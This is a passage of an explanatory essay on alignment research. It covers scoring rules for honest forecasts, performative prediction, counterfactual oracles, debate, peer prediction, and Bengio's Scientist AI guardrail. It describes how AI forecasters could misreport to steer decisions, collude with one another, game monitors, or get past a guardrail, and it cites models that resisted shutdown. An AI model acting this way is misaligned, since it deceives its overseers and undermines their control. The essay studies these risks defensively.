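ARC now hopes to record the structure a network acquires during training, use it to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, and train the network until that estimate is low enough. Mechanistic anomaly detection has become optional in this plan. *A Mike's-Eye View* calls it a potential cure for deceptive alignment but says that nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that it is mostly "on the back burner".

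Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026, and his *Returning to ARC* (2026) describes its plan as two bets: that everything a network does has a good explanation, and that finding such explanations is practical. He thinks the first is very likely true but gives the second less than even odds. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Matolcsi had reported that ARC usually put its chances at 10 to 20 per cent. The 50 per cent estimate from 2021 was the chance that a solution is possible at all, whoever finds it and however long it takes, so it is not directly comparable with either figure.

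Christiano still thinks the work is worthwhile. He sees a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing alignment methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and he considers ARC's approach the most promising single backup. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

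## Can incentives make a strategic agent predict honestly?

The penalties in the last section were meant to influence which reporter training finds. Economists and statisticians instead imagine a forecaster who will say whatever pays best, and look for a payment that makes honesty the best strategy. For an AI system, the training score takes the place of the payment. If that score depends on what happens, the system gains nothing by repeating a human evaluator's mistakes.

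### Proper scoring rules

A *proper scoring rule* pays a forecaster so that its expected payment is highest when it reports its real probability, provided the report does not affect the event. Two such rules are common. If the forecaster reports a probability p, the *quadratic rule* charges it (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. The *logarithmic rule* pays log p if the event happens and log(1 − p) if it doesn't, so the highest possible payment is zero.

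Suppose the forecaster believes that the event has probability q. Its expected loss under the quadratic rule is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term doesn't depend on the report, and the first is zero only if p = q, so an honest report minimises the loss. On the wet day in the weather example, the system believed that the chance of wind was 80 per cent. Its average loss is 0.16 if it reports 0.8, and 0.20 if it reports either 0.6 or 1.

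Under the logarithmic rule, the expected score is q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p). Its slope with respect to p is (q − p) / (p(1 − p)), which is positive when p is below q and negative when p is above q, so the expected score is highest at p = q. Language models already learn to predict text by minimizing the negative of the logarithmic score, and developers can use either rule to train them on resolved forecasting questions.

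The term q(1 − q) measures how unpredictable the event is. It is 0.25 for a coin toss and zero for a certainty. A forecaster who can influence the event has a reason to make this term smaller.

### When the forecast changes the event

A *performative prediction* changes the probability of what it predicts. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. If the AI reports a high probability, frightened readers withdraw their money, which makes a run more likely.

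Suppose that if the AI reports p, the run has probability 0.1 + 0.6p. Only one report is self-consistent, meaning that it is still right after people have read it. It solves p = 0.1 + 0.6p, which gives 0.25. But this is not the report with the lowest expected loss:

| Report p | Probability of a run q | Error (p − q)² | Unpredictability q(1 − q) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
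| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

The AI scores best by reporting that a run is impossible, even though it knows that the chance will then be 10 per cent. The logarithmic rule imposes an infinite penalty for reporting exactly 0 if a run happens, but the best report under that rule is still only about 5 per cent, when the actual chance is about 13 per cent.

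Here the dishonest report at least calms the depositors. If the probability of a run were instead 0.3 + 0.6p, the self-consistent report would be 0.75, but the AI would expect the best score from announcing that a run was certain, which would raise the chance of one to 90 per cent. The quadratic rule rewards whichever outcome is easier to predict, regardless of which one people want.

Honest reporting doesn't determine which outcome the AI brings about either. In the original bank example, the curve relating the AI's report to the resulting probability has self-consistent points at 10, 60 and 90 per cent. The expected quadratic loss is 0.09 at both 10 and 90 per cent, so an AI that made only self-consistent reports would have no reason to prefer the one that keeps the bank open.

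### How far the best report can stray

Near a self-consistent report, a small lie lowers the expected score only slightly because the rule squares the error. The lie also changes how predictable the event is, and this effect shrinks only in proportion to the lie, so some small lie usually raises the score overall. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper rule (one under which only the honest report gets the best expected score when forecasts have no influence) fails in some cases, even when there is just one self-consistent report. They also show that if the relationship between report and event is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best report is almost never self-consistent, unless it gives some outcome a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

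How large the error can be depends on the forecaster's influence. Let L be the most that the event's probability can change per unit of change in the report. For the quadratic rule and an event that either happens or doesn't, the best report satisfies

|p − q| ≤ L × |p − ½|.

With L = 0.2, the report can be wrong by up to 10 percentage points, and in some cases it is wrong by that much. In the bank example, L is 0.6, so the bound is 30 points, and the report of 0 is wrong by 10.

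For yes-or-no events, a suitable scoring rule can make the error as small as one likes, but every such rule has very uneven stakes. The same misreport might cost a human expert millions of dollars when the true probability is near two thirds and a few cents when it is near one half. An AI trained this way could become very bad at predicting events in the range where misreports are penalized only slightly. With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small, and the largest error grows at least in proportion to the forecaster's influence when that influence is small.

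Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random cases in which the probabilities of five outcomes depended linearly on the forecast. Under the quadratic rule, the best report differed from the actual probabilities by an average distance of 0.10, about the same as moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another. These were toy cases, and nobody knows how strongly a real forecaster would influence the events it predicts.

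*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes several ways a model trained on past events could learn to influence future events through its forecasts, even though it can't influence the events it was trained on. For example, the model might search through possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score, or companies might keep using whichever models turned out to be most accurate. A predictor designed to ignore the consequences of its forecasts would avoid the problem, but the methods below are meant to work for an agent that takes those consequences into account.

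### Scoring answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose scoring the AI only when its answer can't influence anyone. Their *counterfactual oracle* works like this:

1. The AI answers a question about the future.
2. With a small probability, say 1 per cent, an *erasure* happens. A machine hides the answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule.
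3. Otherwise the AI gets no reward and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.

Since the AI can earn a reward only when its report is erased unread, it does best by reporting how likely the event is if nobody reads the report. If the bank would have a 20 per cent chance of a run in that case, the AI reports 20 per cent, regardless of how readers would react.

But those readers learn what would have happened without the forecast. In an experiment, a small neural network predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When a forecast became public, the company's profit was 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 per cent of the forecast. The network's error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but if a company would make 6 with its forecast hidden, publishing that forecast of 6 to investors would raise its profit to 7.8.

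This can be an advantage if people ask about a danger so that they can keep the warning from coming true. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes this point and describes a variant in which the erasures happen only in the AI's planning model.

The original design has other drawbacks. If the machine erases 1 per cent of answers, the AI learns from only one question in a hundred, and each time people have to manage without the answer. After an erasure, they also have to carry out whatever the question was about. For example, an answer about whether a medical treatment works is reliable only if somebody tries the treatment after an erasure.

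People who badly want an answer will also ask again. If the machine hides the first answer and they read a second one, the first AI is scored on a world that a forecast has influenced. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes imagine two companies that each ask their own counterfactual oracle about the price of semiconductors. Each oracle assumes that its own forecast stays hidden but that people will read the other one. Together, the oracles can produce the self-fulfilling forecasts that the design was supposed to prevent.

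### Forecasts for plans that nobody carries out

People often want a forecast to help them decide what to do. They could ask what would happen under each option, as the SmartVault's planner does. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) illustrates the benefit with an epidemic. Officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many infections is above 50 per cent, and distancing always works. No single forecast can then be right, because a high one prevents the infections and a low one lets them happen. But the pair of forecasts "few infections with distancing, many without" is right whatever the officials do. This works as long as the forecast affects the outcome only through the choice of action.

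However, the agent can now influence which action people choose, and nobody ever finds out whether its forecasts for the other actions were right. Suppose the guard at the vault can choose between two plans. Plan A has a 50 per cent chance of stopping the thief and plan B has a 25 per cent chance. The guard always picks the plan with the higher forecast, and the agent wants to minimise its quadratic loss:

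- If the agent is honest, the guard picks A, and the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.
- If it claims that A has only a 20 per cent chance and is honest about B, the guard picks B, and the expected loss is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875.

The lie pays, and checking the agent's record won't reveal it. Its forecasts for the plans that the guard carries out are perfectly calibrated.

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule for a single forecaster can prevent this if the rule treats all outcomes alike and the decision-maker always takes the option that looks best. Boeken and colleagues proved a more general impossibility result for ordinary scoring rules when the forecast can influence the choice of action in arbitrary ways. The known solutions all involve tradeoffs.

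One solution is for the guard to choose at random, giving every plan some chance. The guard then divides each score by the probability of choosing that plan, so a plan with a 1 per cent chance counts a hundred times as much when it is chosen. On average, every forecast counts equally, and the agent gains nothing by steering the choice. But the guard has to be willing to carry out terrible plans occasionally, and few people could commit to that.

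The guard could instead reward the agent according to how good the outcome is. The agent then does best when the guard picks the best plan. It can still give false probabilities as long as they lead to the same choice, but Boeken and colleagues show that adding a small proper score for the chosen plan corrects this if the best plan is better than the others by a known margin. The larger problem is that people must specify how valuable a good outcome is and be able to recognise one. If they reward the agent when a diamond appears on the screen, they will also reward it for a convincing fake.

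A third solution is to estimate how unpredictable the outcome was and subtract that from the loss, which leaves only the error (p − q)². This requires at least two observed outcomes for each action that people take, so it suits a hospital with many similar patients better than a vault with one diamond. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) also lists another option, which is to score forecasts against something people can observe before they make the decision.

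### Making predictors compete

Hudson gets around the 2010 result by using at least two predictors. Each one's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others, so the scores always add up to zero. If the guard chooses a plan that is easier to predict, every predictor's accuracy rises equally and the gains cancel out. The guard follows an "optimistic" rule, judging each plan by its most favourable forecast.

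Suppose the first predictor gives plan A a 20 per cent chance and the second honestly gives it 50 per cent. The guard follows the second and picks A. The first predictor's expected loss is 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 and the second's is 0.25, so the liar's expected score is 0.25 − 0.34 = −0.09 and the honest predictor's is +0.09. If both lie the same way, the guard picks B and both get zero, but either could then gain 0.09 by telling the truth about A. Exaggerating a bad plan's chances doesn't help either, because the guard would carry out the plan and see how often it works.

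Hudson proves that in every equilibrium (where no predictor can gain by changing only its own report), the guard picks the best plan and all the forecasts for that plan are honest. By halving the list each time, the guard could choose among a thousand plans in about ten comparisons. Hudson also proves that any symmetric rule with these properties must be zero-sum, so developers are unlikely to create the right incentives by accident.

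Forecasts for the rejected plans are less reliable because the predictors have little reason to be accurate about them, though they also have no reason to lie. The guard can fix this by sometimes choosing at random among plans that are good enough to risk. This is much easier to accept than occasionally carrying out a disastrous plan.

In a toy experiment with eight actions and eight outcomes, Hudson trained predictors to take their influence on the decision into account. Without competition, their average accuracy over all the actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. When predictors competed under zero-sum scoring, both accuracy and results kept improving. Competition between two slightly different predictions from the same model also removed manipulation that the model had already learned, and it worked faster than removing the incentive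 to manipulate.

The proofs assume that every predictor knows the true probabilities. In practice, predictors will have different information, and an optimistic guard might follow a predictor that is sincerely mistaken about a bad plan. The experiment included small disagreements of this kind, and they did no serious harm, but nobody has proved that the incentives still hold in general.

### Debate when the truth never arrives

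All the rules so far need an observed outcome to score a forecast. If a perfect fake replaces the diamond, the camera may show a diamond forever, and nobody can score the forecast. Some methods therefore use other AI systems to check an answer.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems give competing answers and take turns arguing before a human judge, and the one that convinces the judge wins. Each debater therefore has an incentive to expose its opponent's lies. The proposal depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute, so that honesty is the best strategy even if the debaters know far more than the judge.

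In the first experiment in "AI Safety via Debate", the judge was an image classifier that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image, argued for different digits, and took turns revealing pixels to the judge. The judge was right 89 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent when the pixels were picked at random.

Khan and colleagues, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), had language models debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. The debaters could quote from the story, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the correct answer from two options 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without help. Language models acting as judges improved from 48 to 76 per cent. Kenton and colleagues, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging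 strong LLMs* (2024), also found that debate helped with such tasks, but the results were mixed when the judge had all the information the debaters had.

These results are encouraging for questions that a single piece of evidence, such as a quotation, can settle. In the SmartVault, though, the decisive evidence might be a property of transistors that no judge has heard of.

Long arguments can be judged through *recursive debate*, in which one debater splits its claim into smaller claims and the other picks one to dispute. They repeat this until the judge can check what is left. But *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes how a dishonest debater can split a false claim so that only one of the smaller claims is false and neither side can find it.

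Suppose a dishonest debater claims that an enormous number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. The debater divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. The honest debater may know from a quick test that the number isn't prime, but it has no practical way to find the factor. If it disputes a range at random, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the one that contains the factor.

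In the 2025 version, the second debater is an *estimator*, who gives a probability for every smaller claim instead of picking one. The first debater, the *prover*, must then choose one of these estimates and argue that it is too high or too low. The estimator can give each range a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing the factor. This is consistent with the number not being prime, and the prover can't show that any particular estimate is wrong, because it can't locate the factor either. There is a proof that honesty can win without much more computation than the opponent uses, but it assumes that tiny errors in the estimates don't change the overall answer. That may not hold for a long chain of reasoning in which every step must be correct.

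### Peer prediction

*Peer prediction* rewards one participant, the *source*, according to how much its answer helps someone else predict what another participant, the *target*, will say. It doesn't require an outcome to check the answer against, or a judge who can follow the argument.

Suppose two systems, the source and the target, inspect the vault separately. The real diamond is there half the time, and each system gets the right answer 90 per cent of the time. Without the source's answer, an observer gives a 50 per cent chance that the target will say "yes", with an expected quadratic loss of 0.25. If the source honestly says "yes", the observer raises this to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 per cent, and the expected loss falls to about 0.15. The source's reward is the difference, about 0.10, which can be calculated without knowing whether the diamond is there. If the source answered at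 random, its reward would be zero.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies this to language models. Other models, called experts, act as the observers. The resulting scores are used to rank a model's responses, either to evaluate the model or to train it to prefer the better ones. The paper reports that the method resists deception by strong models even with weak supervision.

But the systems are paid for being predictable from one another's answers, and they could achieve this by sharing something other than the truth. Suppose both report what the camera shows, and it shows a diamond half the time. Their answers then always match, the observer's loss falls to zero, and the source earns 0.25 instead of 0.10. Two human simulators could therefore earn more than two honest systems. This strategy fails if the target answers honestly from its own inspection and the camera is a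 poor guide to the truth, so peer prediction works best when at least some participants are already honest.

### Outside stakes and collusion

All these methods assume that the agent cares only about its score. Under the quadratic rule, a forecast that differs from the agent's belief by ten percentage points lowers its average score by only 0.01, so an agent that gains more than this from the resulting decision will distort its forecast. Developers can scale up the scores so that lying carries a larger penalty, but an agent that wants to get the diamond out of the vault might give up its entire score for one successful theft. As a counterfactual oracle, such an agent would lose reward in the 1 per cent of cases with an erasure and use the other 99 per cent to influence its readers.

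A trained model may also not be aiming for high scores. Even under a perfect scoring rule, the deceptive predictor described earlier would forecast accurately throughout training and lie about the plan that mattered.

Having several agents helps only if they actually compete. Suppose two predictors under zero-sum scoring both want the guard to choose plan B. Both claim that plan A has a 20 per cent chance, and both score zero, the same as if both had been honest. A predictor that cared only about its score would gain 0.09 by answering honestly while the other lied, but two copies of the same model with the same information will probably give the same answer, so neither can count on being the only honest one. Two debaters can likewise keep quiet about flaws in each other's arguments, since one of them will win anyway.

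Limiting what each system can say doesn't stop systems from working together to produce a harmful message. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose an oracle that can choose only from a short list of safe answers. But even if every message of up to five bits is safe, two of these oracles could each supply half of an unsafe ten-bit message. They suggest checking and rewarding the first oracle's answer before asking the second, which is impossible if nobody can verify half an answer.

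Developers can make collusion harder by using models from different sources and preventing them from communicating. But two models that understand people well can each work out what the judge or guard expects to hear and give the same false answer without exchanging a message.

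## Can a predictor be built that has no aims of its own?

Rewards for honest forecasts stop working if the AI cares about something else more than its score. Two proposals try to avoid this by building a predictor that has no aims. Such a predictor could foresee that its forecast will start a bank run, but it wouldn't choose the forecast for that reason. One proposal is to ask language models only for carefully chosen kinds of text. The other, Scientist AI, comes from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and changes both the training data and the training objective.

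### Language models as predictors

In *pre-training*, a language model learns to continue text, most of it from the internet. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) compares such a model to the predictor in the SmartVault, which forecasts what a camera will show. The language model's "camera" is the whole process that turns events in the world into text on the internet and then into training data. To predict that text well, a model has to represent the world that produced it, including the people who write and the things they write about.

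*Conditioning* means giving the model an observation and asking what else is likely to be true. A prompt serves as such an observation. If it is the first page of a research paper, the model infers what sort of world would contain that page and continues the text accordingly. The model can also infer earlier events from later ones. For example, if someone digs up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was probably already there yesterday.

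Hubinger and colleagues asked what people could safely do with such a model without first solving ELK. People can condition the model only on what the camera could record, so they can use "the camera shows a diamond" but not "the diamond is there". The model is therefore a poor guide to which plan the vault should carry out, but it could still forecast what good researchers would write. In the main example, people give the model the beginning of a text by researchers who have made progress on AI alignment, and the model predicts the rest.

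A model's prediction depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. When Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that there was no single solution, which is a fair prediction of what a page with that title would contain. When they presented the text as a technical report from ARC, it wrote that there was a full solution. But such a report need not contain the best solution the model could produce.

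More detailed conditions can help. If developers label every training text with its date and web address, people can later ask for an article on a reliable website and are less likely to get a parody. Forecasts of future texts are harder to get. One version of GPT-3.5 often judged newspaper articles dated after 2022 to be inauthentic, and Hubinger and colleagues tentatively concluded that it treated text about the future as fiction. They suggest training on texts in chronological order, so that the model always predicts later texts from earlier ones.

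### When the likeliest author is a malign AI

The main danger is that the model may predict text by an AI that wants to harm its readers. An exceptionally strong game of chess would have come from exceptional human players in 1990, but almost certainly from a computer by 2022. The same may happen with research, so the better the text people ask for, the more likely the model is to predict what an AI would write.

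Suppose people ask a predictive model for a complete solution to alignment that appears next year. The model predicts that one in 1,000 papers on the subject will come from a powerful AI that is trying to manipulate people, and the rest from humans. It also predicts that one in ten of the AI's papers will look like a complete solution, compared with one in a million human papers. AI papers that look like a complete solution then make up 0.001 × 0.1, or one in 10,000, of all papers, and human ones make up about one in a million. The model therefore assigns a 99 per cent probability that the AI wrote the requested paper, and its output is a prediction of what that AI would have written.

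The model's text may manipulate people even though the model has no wish to. The model doesn't need to be superintelligent for this to happen, since even a human who did their best to imitate a malign superintelligence would be a dangerous adviser. Nor does the training data need to include text by such an AI, as long as the model can infer that one might exist.

Asking for less reduces the danger. If people want only a useful paper, and one in ten human papers and half of the AI's papers would be useful, the AI's share of the papers that qualify falls to about 0.5 per cent.

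Hubinger and colleagues' basic remedy is to ask the model for human work from a world without powerful AIs. If the prompt lowered the AI's share of all papers from one in 1,000 to one in ten million, the AI would account for only about 1 per cent of the complete solutions. People could also ask for text from the present, when powerful AIs are rarer than they may be later. But a complete solution today would be so surprising that the model might again attribute it to an AI. Developers could remove from the training data whatever makes the request implausible, but the model might then learn to predict the filter.

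Without a remedy like this, the method helps only if the future was going to be safe anyway, because a model that predicts misaligned AIs will be common will also predict text written by them.

The model also needs to predict what a particular process of data collection would record. If it instead predicts whatever text it will see next, it may treat its own output as the thing to predict, and any output would then be a correct prediction.

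### Why prediction may be the easiest goal to train

Hubinger and colleagues called prediction the easiest inner alignment problem they knew of, because its objective is simple. "Predict what this camera will record" fits in a sentence, and the training data contain the right answer to every example. A goal like "help people" has many parts, and a network could learn most of them and still get one badly wrong. Hubinger and colleagues also thought pre-training was relatively unlikely to produce a deceptive agent, and hoped that tools for looking inside the model would deal with much of the remaining risk.

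Training a model on a simple objective does not guarantee that the model learns that objective. Hubinger and colleagues list other things a language model might turn out to be instead, including a loose collection of rules of thumb, an agent that wants to predict accurately in the long run, or a deceptive agent that wants power. A pure predictor makes each answer the best forecast it can, while an agent that cares about long-run accuracy might give a worse answer now to make the world easier to predict later. Pre-training can't distinguish the two, because the training text is fixed and no answer can change what comes next.

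### What reinforcement changes

The proposal dates from early 2023 and relies mainly on pre-training. Developers now also train leading models heavily with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results such as a user's approval or a program that passes its tests. After this training, the model's output is no longer simply a forecast of what somebody would write.

A little reinforcement can still fit the picture of a predictor. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the pre-trained model's probabilities. With the usual penalty, the best policy gives each text x a probability proportional to

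p(x) × exp(r(x)/β),

where p(x) is its probability after pre-training, r(x) is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty. This resembles conditioning on the text being a good one. Suppose that 10 per cent of the pre-trained model's answers would earn a reward of 1 and the rest would earn nothing. With β = 1, the rewarded answers rise to 23 per cent. With β = 0.1, they rise to more than 99.9 per cent. When the penalty is weak, it hardly matters how likely anybody was to write the answer, as long as it earns the reward.

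Hubinger and colleagues were uncertain whether models trained on human feedback were best understood as predictors. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues go further and argue that such training selects outputs for their effects on people. They expect this to create *implicit agency*, meaning goals that no designer specified. They cite experiments in which models noticed they were being tested and changed their behaviour, or resisted shutdown.

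Those experiments don't show that reinforcement alone is the cause, and Bengio and colleagues suspect that a model can also pick up drives such as self-preservation by imitating people. But the argument from simplicity was about predicting text, so it doesn't apply to a model trained to get results. Developers could go back to models that have only been pre-trained, but these are harder to use. When Hubinger and colleagues tried one in its most predictable setting, it tended to repeat itself and recite memorised passages.

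### Separating "someone claimed X" from "X is true"

Bengio set out the idea of a Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Such an AI would try to explain the world rather than act in it, and its training objective would not depend on its interactions with the world. LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, developed this idea into a more formal design in its July 2026 paper.

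The design starts by rewriting the training data. Most sentences become records of who said what. For example, the claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards becomes a record that the Flat Earth Society said so on its website in 2025. Even "Hello!" becomes a record that somebody said hello. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements appear as facts.

The system must then explain these records. Whenever someone claims X, it must consider "X is true" as one possible cause of the claim and estimate the probability that X is true. A component called the *Explainer* generates further hypotheses, and the predictor assigns probabilities to those too.

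Suppose a drug has an even chance of working. Its maker would claim it works with 95 per cent probability if it does, and with 90 per cent probability if it doesn't. For an independent laboratory, those probabilities would be 80 and 10 per cent. The maker's claim raises the probability that the drug works from 50 to only 51 per cent, but the laboratory's claim alone would raise it to 89 per cent. A system that imitated text might learn that people usually say the drug works, whereas this predictor has to work out how much each statement should change the probability that it does.

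People then ask the system whether the drug works, not what somebody would say about the drug. This also addresses the danger of malign AI authors. If the data include a text by such an AI, the system estimates whether the text is true instead of continuing it.

It is less clear whether the system will understand "X is true" as people do. In the SmartVault, the camera's picture is a measurement and the guard's report is a claim, but no record directly establishes whether the diamond is there. Bengio and colleagues argue that a statement's meaning follows from how it relates to many others, such as paraphrases, implications and measurements. They also expect facts to be the most compact explanation, because one fact can explain what many people say.

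A human simulator, which reports what a careful observer would conclude, could pass most of these tests. Its answers, like true ones, stay consistent under paraphrasing and fit nearly all the evidence. Whether they are less compact than the truth depends on how the system represents the world, which is also why the penalty on complexity failed. Bengio and colleagues present their view of meaning as an assumption that needs testing, and they don't yet have a finished method for rewriting the data.

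They also accept that ELK remains partly unsolved, because the system might know things it can't put into words. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argues that a partial solution is enough for safety because the system won't lie, even though it may withhold knowledge.

### Training that ignores consequences

The Scientist AI is allowed to predict the effects of its own answers, and its training includes questions about them. But developers must never favour one version of it because of those effects. They can't reward it for what happens after they publish a forecast, or keep the version whose published forecasts came true most often. They train it on a fixed set of records and can use later events only as data for a later training run. Bengio and colleagues call this *consequence invariance* and a predictor trained this way *disinterested*.

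The formal definition uses symmetry. Imagine swapping some possible futures for others, without changing the past or any probabilities that the system assigned before seeing data. If Q is a predictor and σQ is the same predictor after the swap, a consequence-invariant objective J gives both the same score:

J(Q) = J(σQ).

If the objective secretly favoured one future over an equally probable one, swapping them would change the score.

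In one example, a marker moves one step at a time, left or right, along a number line. The predictor forecasts the chance of a step to the right, and the published forecast becomes the actual chance if it lies between 25 and 75 per cent. Any forecast in that range is correct, so a predictor with an aim could steer the marker to +5 without making a mistake. It would forecast a high chance of a step to the right whenever the marker was below +5, including at +3 and at −3.

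Swapping left and right everywhere turns a step to the left at −3 into a step to the right at +3. A consequence-invariant predictor has to give both steps the same probability, so it can't steer towards +5 from both places. It could still steer towards 0, because the swap leaves 0 where it is. Bengio and colleagues point out this gap.

When several forecasts would come true if published, separate code chooses between them by a rule that people can inspect. In the earlier bank example, where forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent were all self-consistent, the rule could be to publish the one that makes a run least likely.

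Bengio and colleagues prove that the ideal predictor, which draws exactly the right conclusions from its data and starting assumptions, is consequence-invariant. A real predictor will make errors that break this invariance, so they apply the requirement to the training process. They admit that the requirement is hard to verify from the system's behaviour.

### The safety theorem

Training might produce a harmful predictor by accident, even if it never rewards harm. The main theorem limits the chance of this. The designers specify a harmful event, such as the system escaping human control. A predictor is *dangerous* if using it behind a safety filter would raise the odds of this event by more than a set limit, compared with never answering. These odds are the ideal predictor's estimates, so the theorem doesn't protect against harms that nobody could have foreseen from the data.

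Bengio and colleagues then group all possible predictors by their training error. For every step of training, they prove that

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, when the network's parameters are still random. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a group. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion.

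The proof takes only a few lines if C is assumed to be finite. Showing that C and R are small is harder. For R, Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a chatbot gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, which requires the predictor to approve 100 harmful replies to each. If 1 per cent of predictors made each of these 10,000 mistakes, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all of them would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. For C, they argue that no training signal points towards harm, so training could favour dangerous predictors only by coincidence.

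Independence is only an illustration, but real mistakes often have a common cause. A human simulator would underestimate every harm that people couldn't see, so one learned rule could produce all 10,000 mistakes without any aim. Such a predictor still counts as dangerous under the theorem, but then R or C might be large, and nobody can calculate either directly.

The argument also requires that the data and starting assumptions not steer the system towards harm, and that even the ideal predictor be safe enough behind the filter. The theorem does not cover misuse by people or isolated honest mistakes.

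Bengio and colleagues propose experiments but report none. Researchers could ask a predictor pairs of questions that differ only in whether they concern a fact or a claim, and check whether the answers differ as they should. They could also train many predictors and look for dangerous ones among those with similar training error. Finding many would mean that R is not small, but R could still be too large if they found none, because the search might miss dangerous predictors that are rare but still common enough to matter.

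### Does the impossibility theorem apply?

Friedl and colleagues proved that training on feedback can't guarantee honesty. They write that their results also apply to systems without agency, and they name the 2025 version of Scientist AI. The LawZero paper doesn't discuss their theorem, although Francis Rhys Ward co-wrote both papers.

Both results can be true, because the impossibility theorem doesn't establish how likely a dishonest system is. Bengio and colleagues argue that training will almost never produce one.

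The two papers differ over what developers can put in the training objective. The impossibility theorem assumes that the objective rewards agreement with an evaluator. Bengio and colleagues assume an objective that has one best answer to every question, even questions nobody can check. That answer is the probability that follows from the data and the starting assumptions. If developers had such an objective and training fully achieved it, a human simulator whose answers differed from those probabilities would score worse, and the impossibility theorem wouldn't apply.

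But developers can't look up the right probability that the diamond is in the vault. They can instead penalise answers that contradict one another. For example, a system that gives A a 90 per cent chance, and B a 90 per cent chance if A is true, should give both together an 81 per cent chance, not 50. As with the earlier penalty on inconsistent answers, a false but consistent story could still pass. Avoiding this depends on the starting assumptions, and it is unclear whether they would favour the truth over what people would believe.

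Real training also stops before it reaches the best possible score. Several systems may then do equally well, and the developers again have to show that training is unlikely to pick a dishonest one. Bengio and colleagues need C and R to be small at this step, while Friedl and colleagues assume that the developers cannot rule out the dishonest system. Nobody has yet built an objective that would settle this question.

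The two papers also define honesty differently. Friedl and colleagues compare an answer with the system's own beliefs, while Bengio and colleagues, in the LawZero paper, compare it with the ideal predictor's answer. A system could therefore meet the LawZero paper's accuracy standard and still leave something it knows out of its answers.

### A guardrail or the core of an agent

LawZero (2026) plans to use the predictor as a *guardrail* for other AI systems. When an agent proposes an action, the predictor estimates the chance of harm with and without it. If the action raises the odds too much, separate code blocks it. For example, a guardrail that allows the odds to double at most would block an action that raises the chance of a disaster from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000.

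Small risks can add up. If each of 100 actions raises the odds of harm by 5 per cent, together they multiply the odds by about 130, even though the guardrail would approve each one. Bengio and colleagues therefore also set a limit for the whole period of use, but don't specify how to divide it among single actions. The guardrail also treats doing nothing as safe, which may be wrong if a patient needs urgent treatment. And the safety argument doesn't cover an agent that tries to get past the guardrail by looking for harmful actions that the predictor wrongly rates as safe.

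The predictor could also become the core of an agent. Ordinary code would propose actions, use tools and query the predictor about what would happen. The system as a whole would have goals, but people could read them in the code. The 2026 theorem doesn't cover such agents. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the 80,000 Hours podcast, says Bengio believes his newer research preserves the safety guarantees in a capable agent.

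### Cost, competition and answers that are plans

Wiblin also reports the objection that leading AI systems are improving so fast, and cost so much to match, that Scientist AI may arrive too late. Bengio replies that Scientist AI need not cost more and that developers could build it in stages. In the paper, he and his colleagues argue that the rewritten data contain everything in the original text, so the same networks and computing power should be enough, but they have not tested this. Their design also doesn't start from an existing language model, so developers would have to pay for training from scratch.

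Companies also want systems that can run experiments and learn from the results. Bengio and colleagues reply that separate code can run the experiments and pass the findings to the predictor. That code may choose whichever experiment would most improve the predictions, but the predictor must not be trained with rewards for the effects of its answers. If such rewards are what make today's agents so capable, a company that follows this rule may fall behind one that doesn't.

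A language model that predicts human work has another limitation. If people ask it for something that no plausible author could write, it will predict a failed attempt, however capable the model is.

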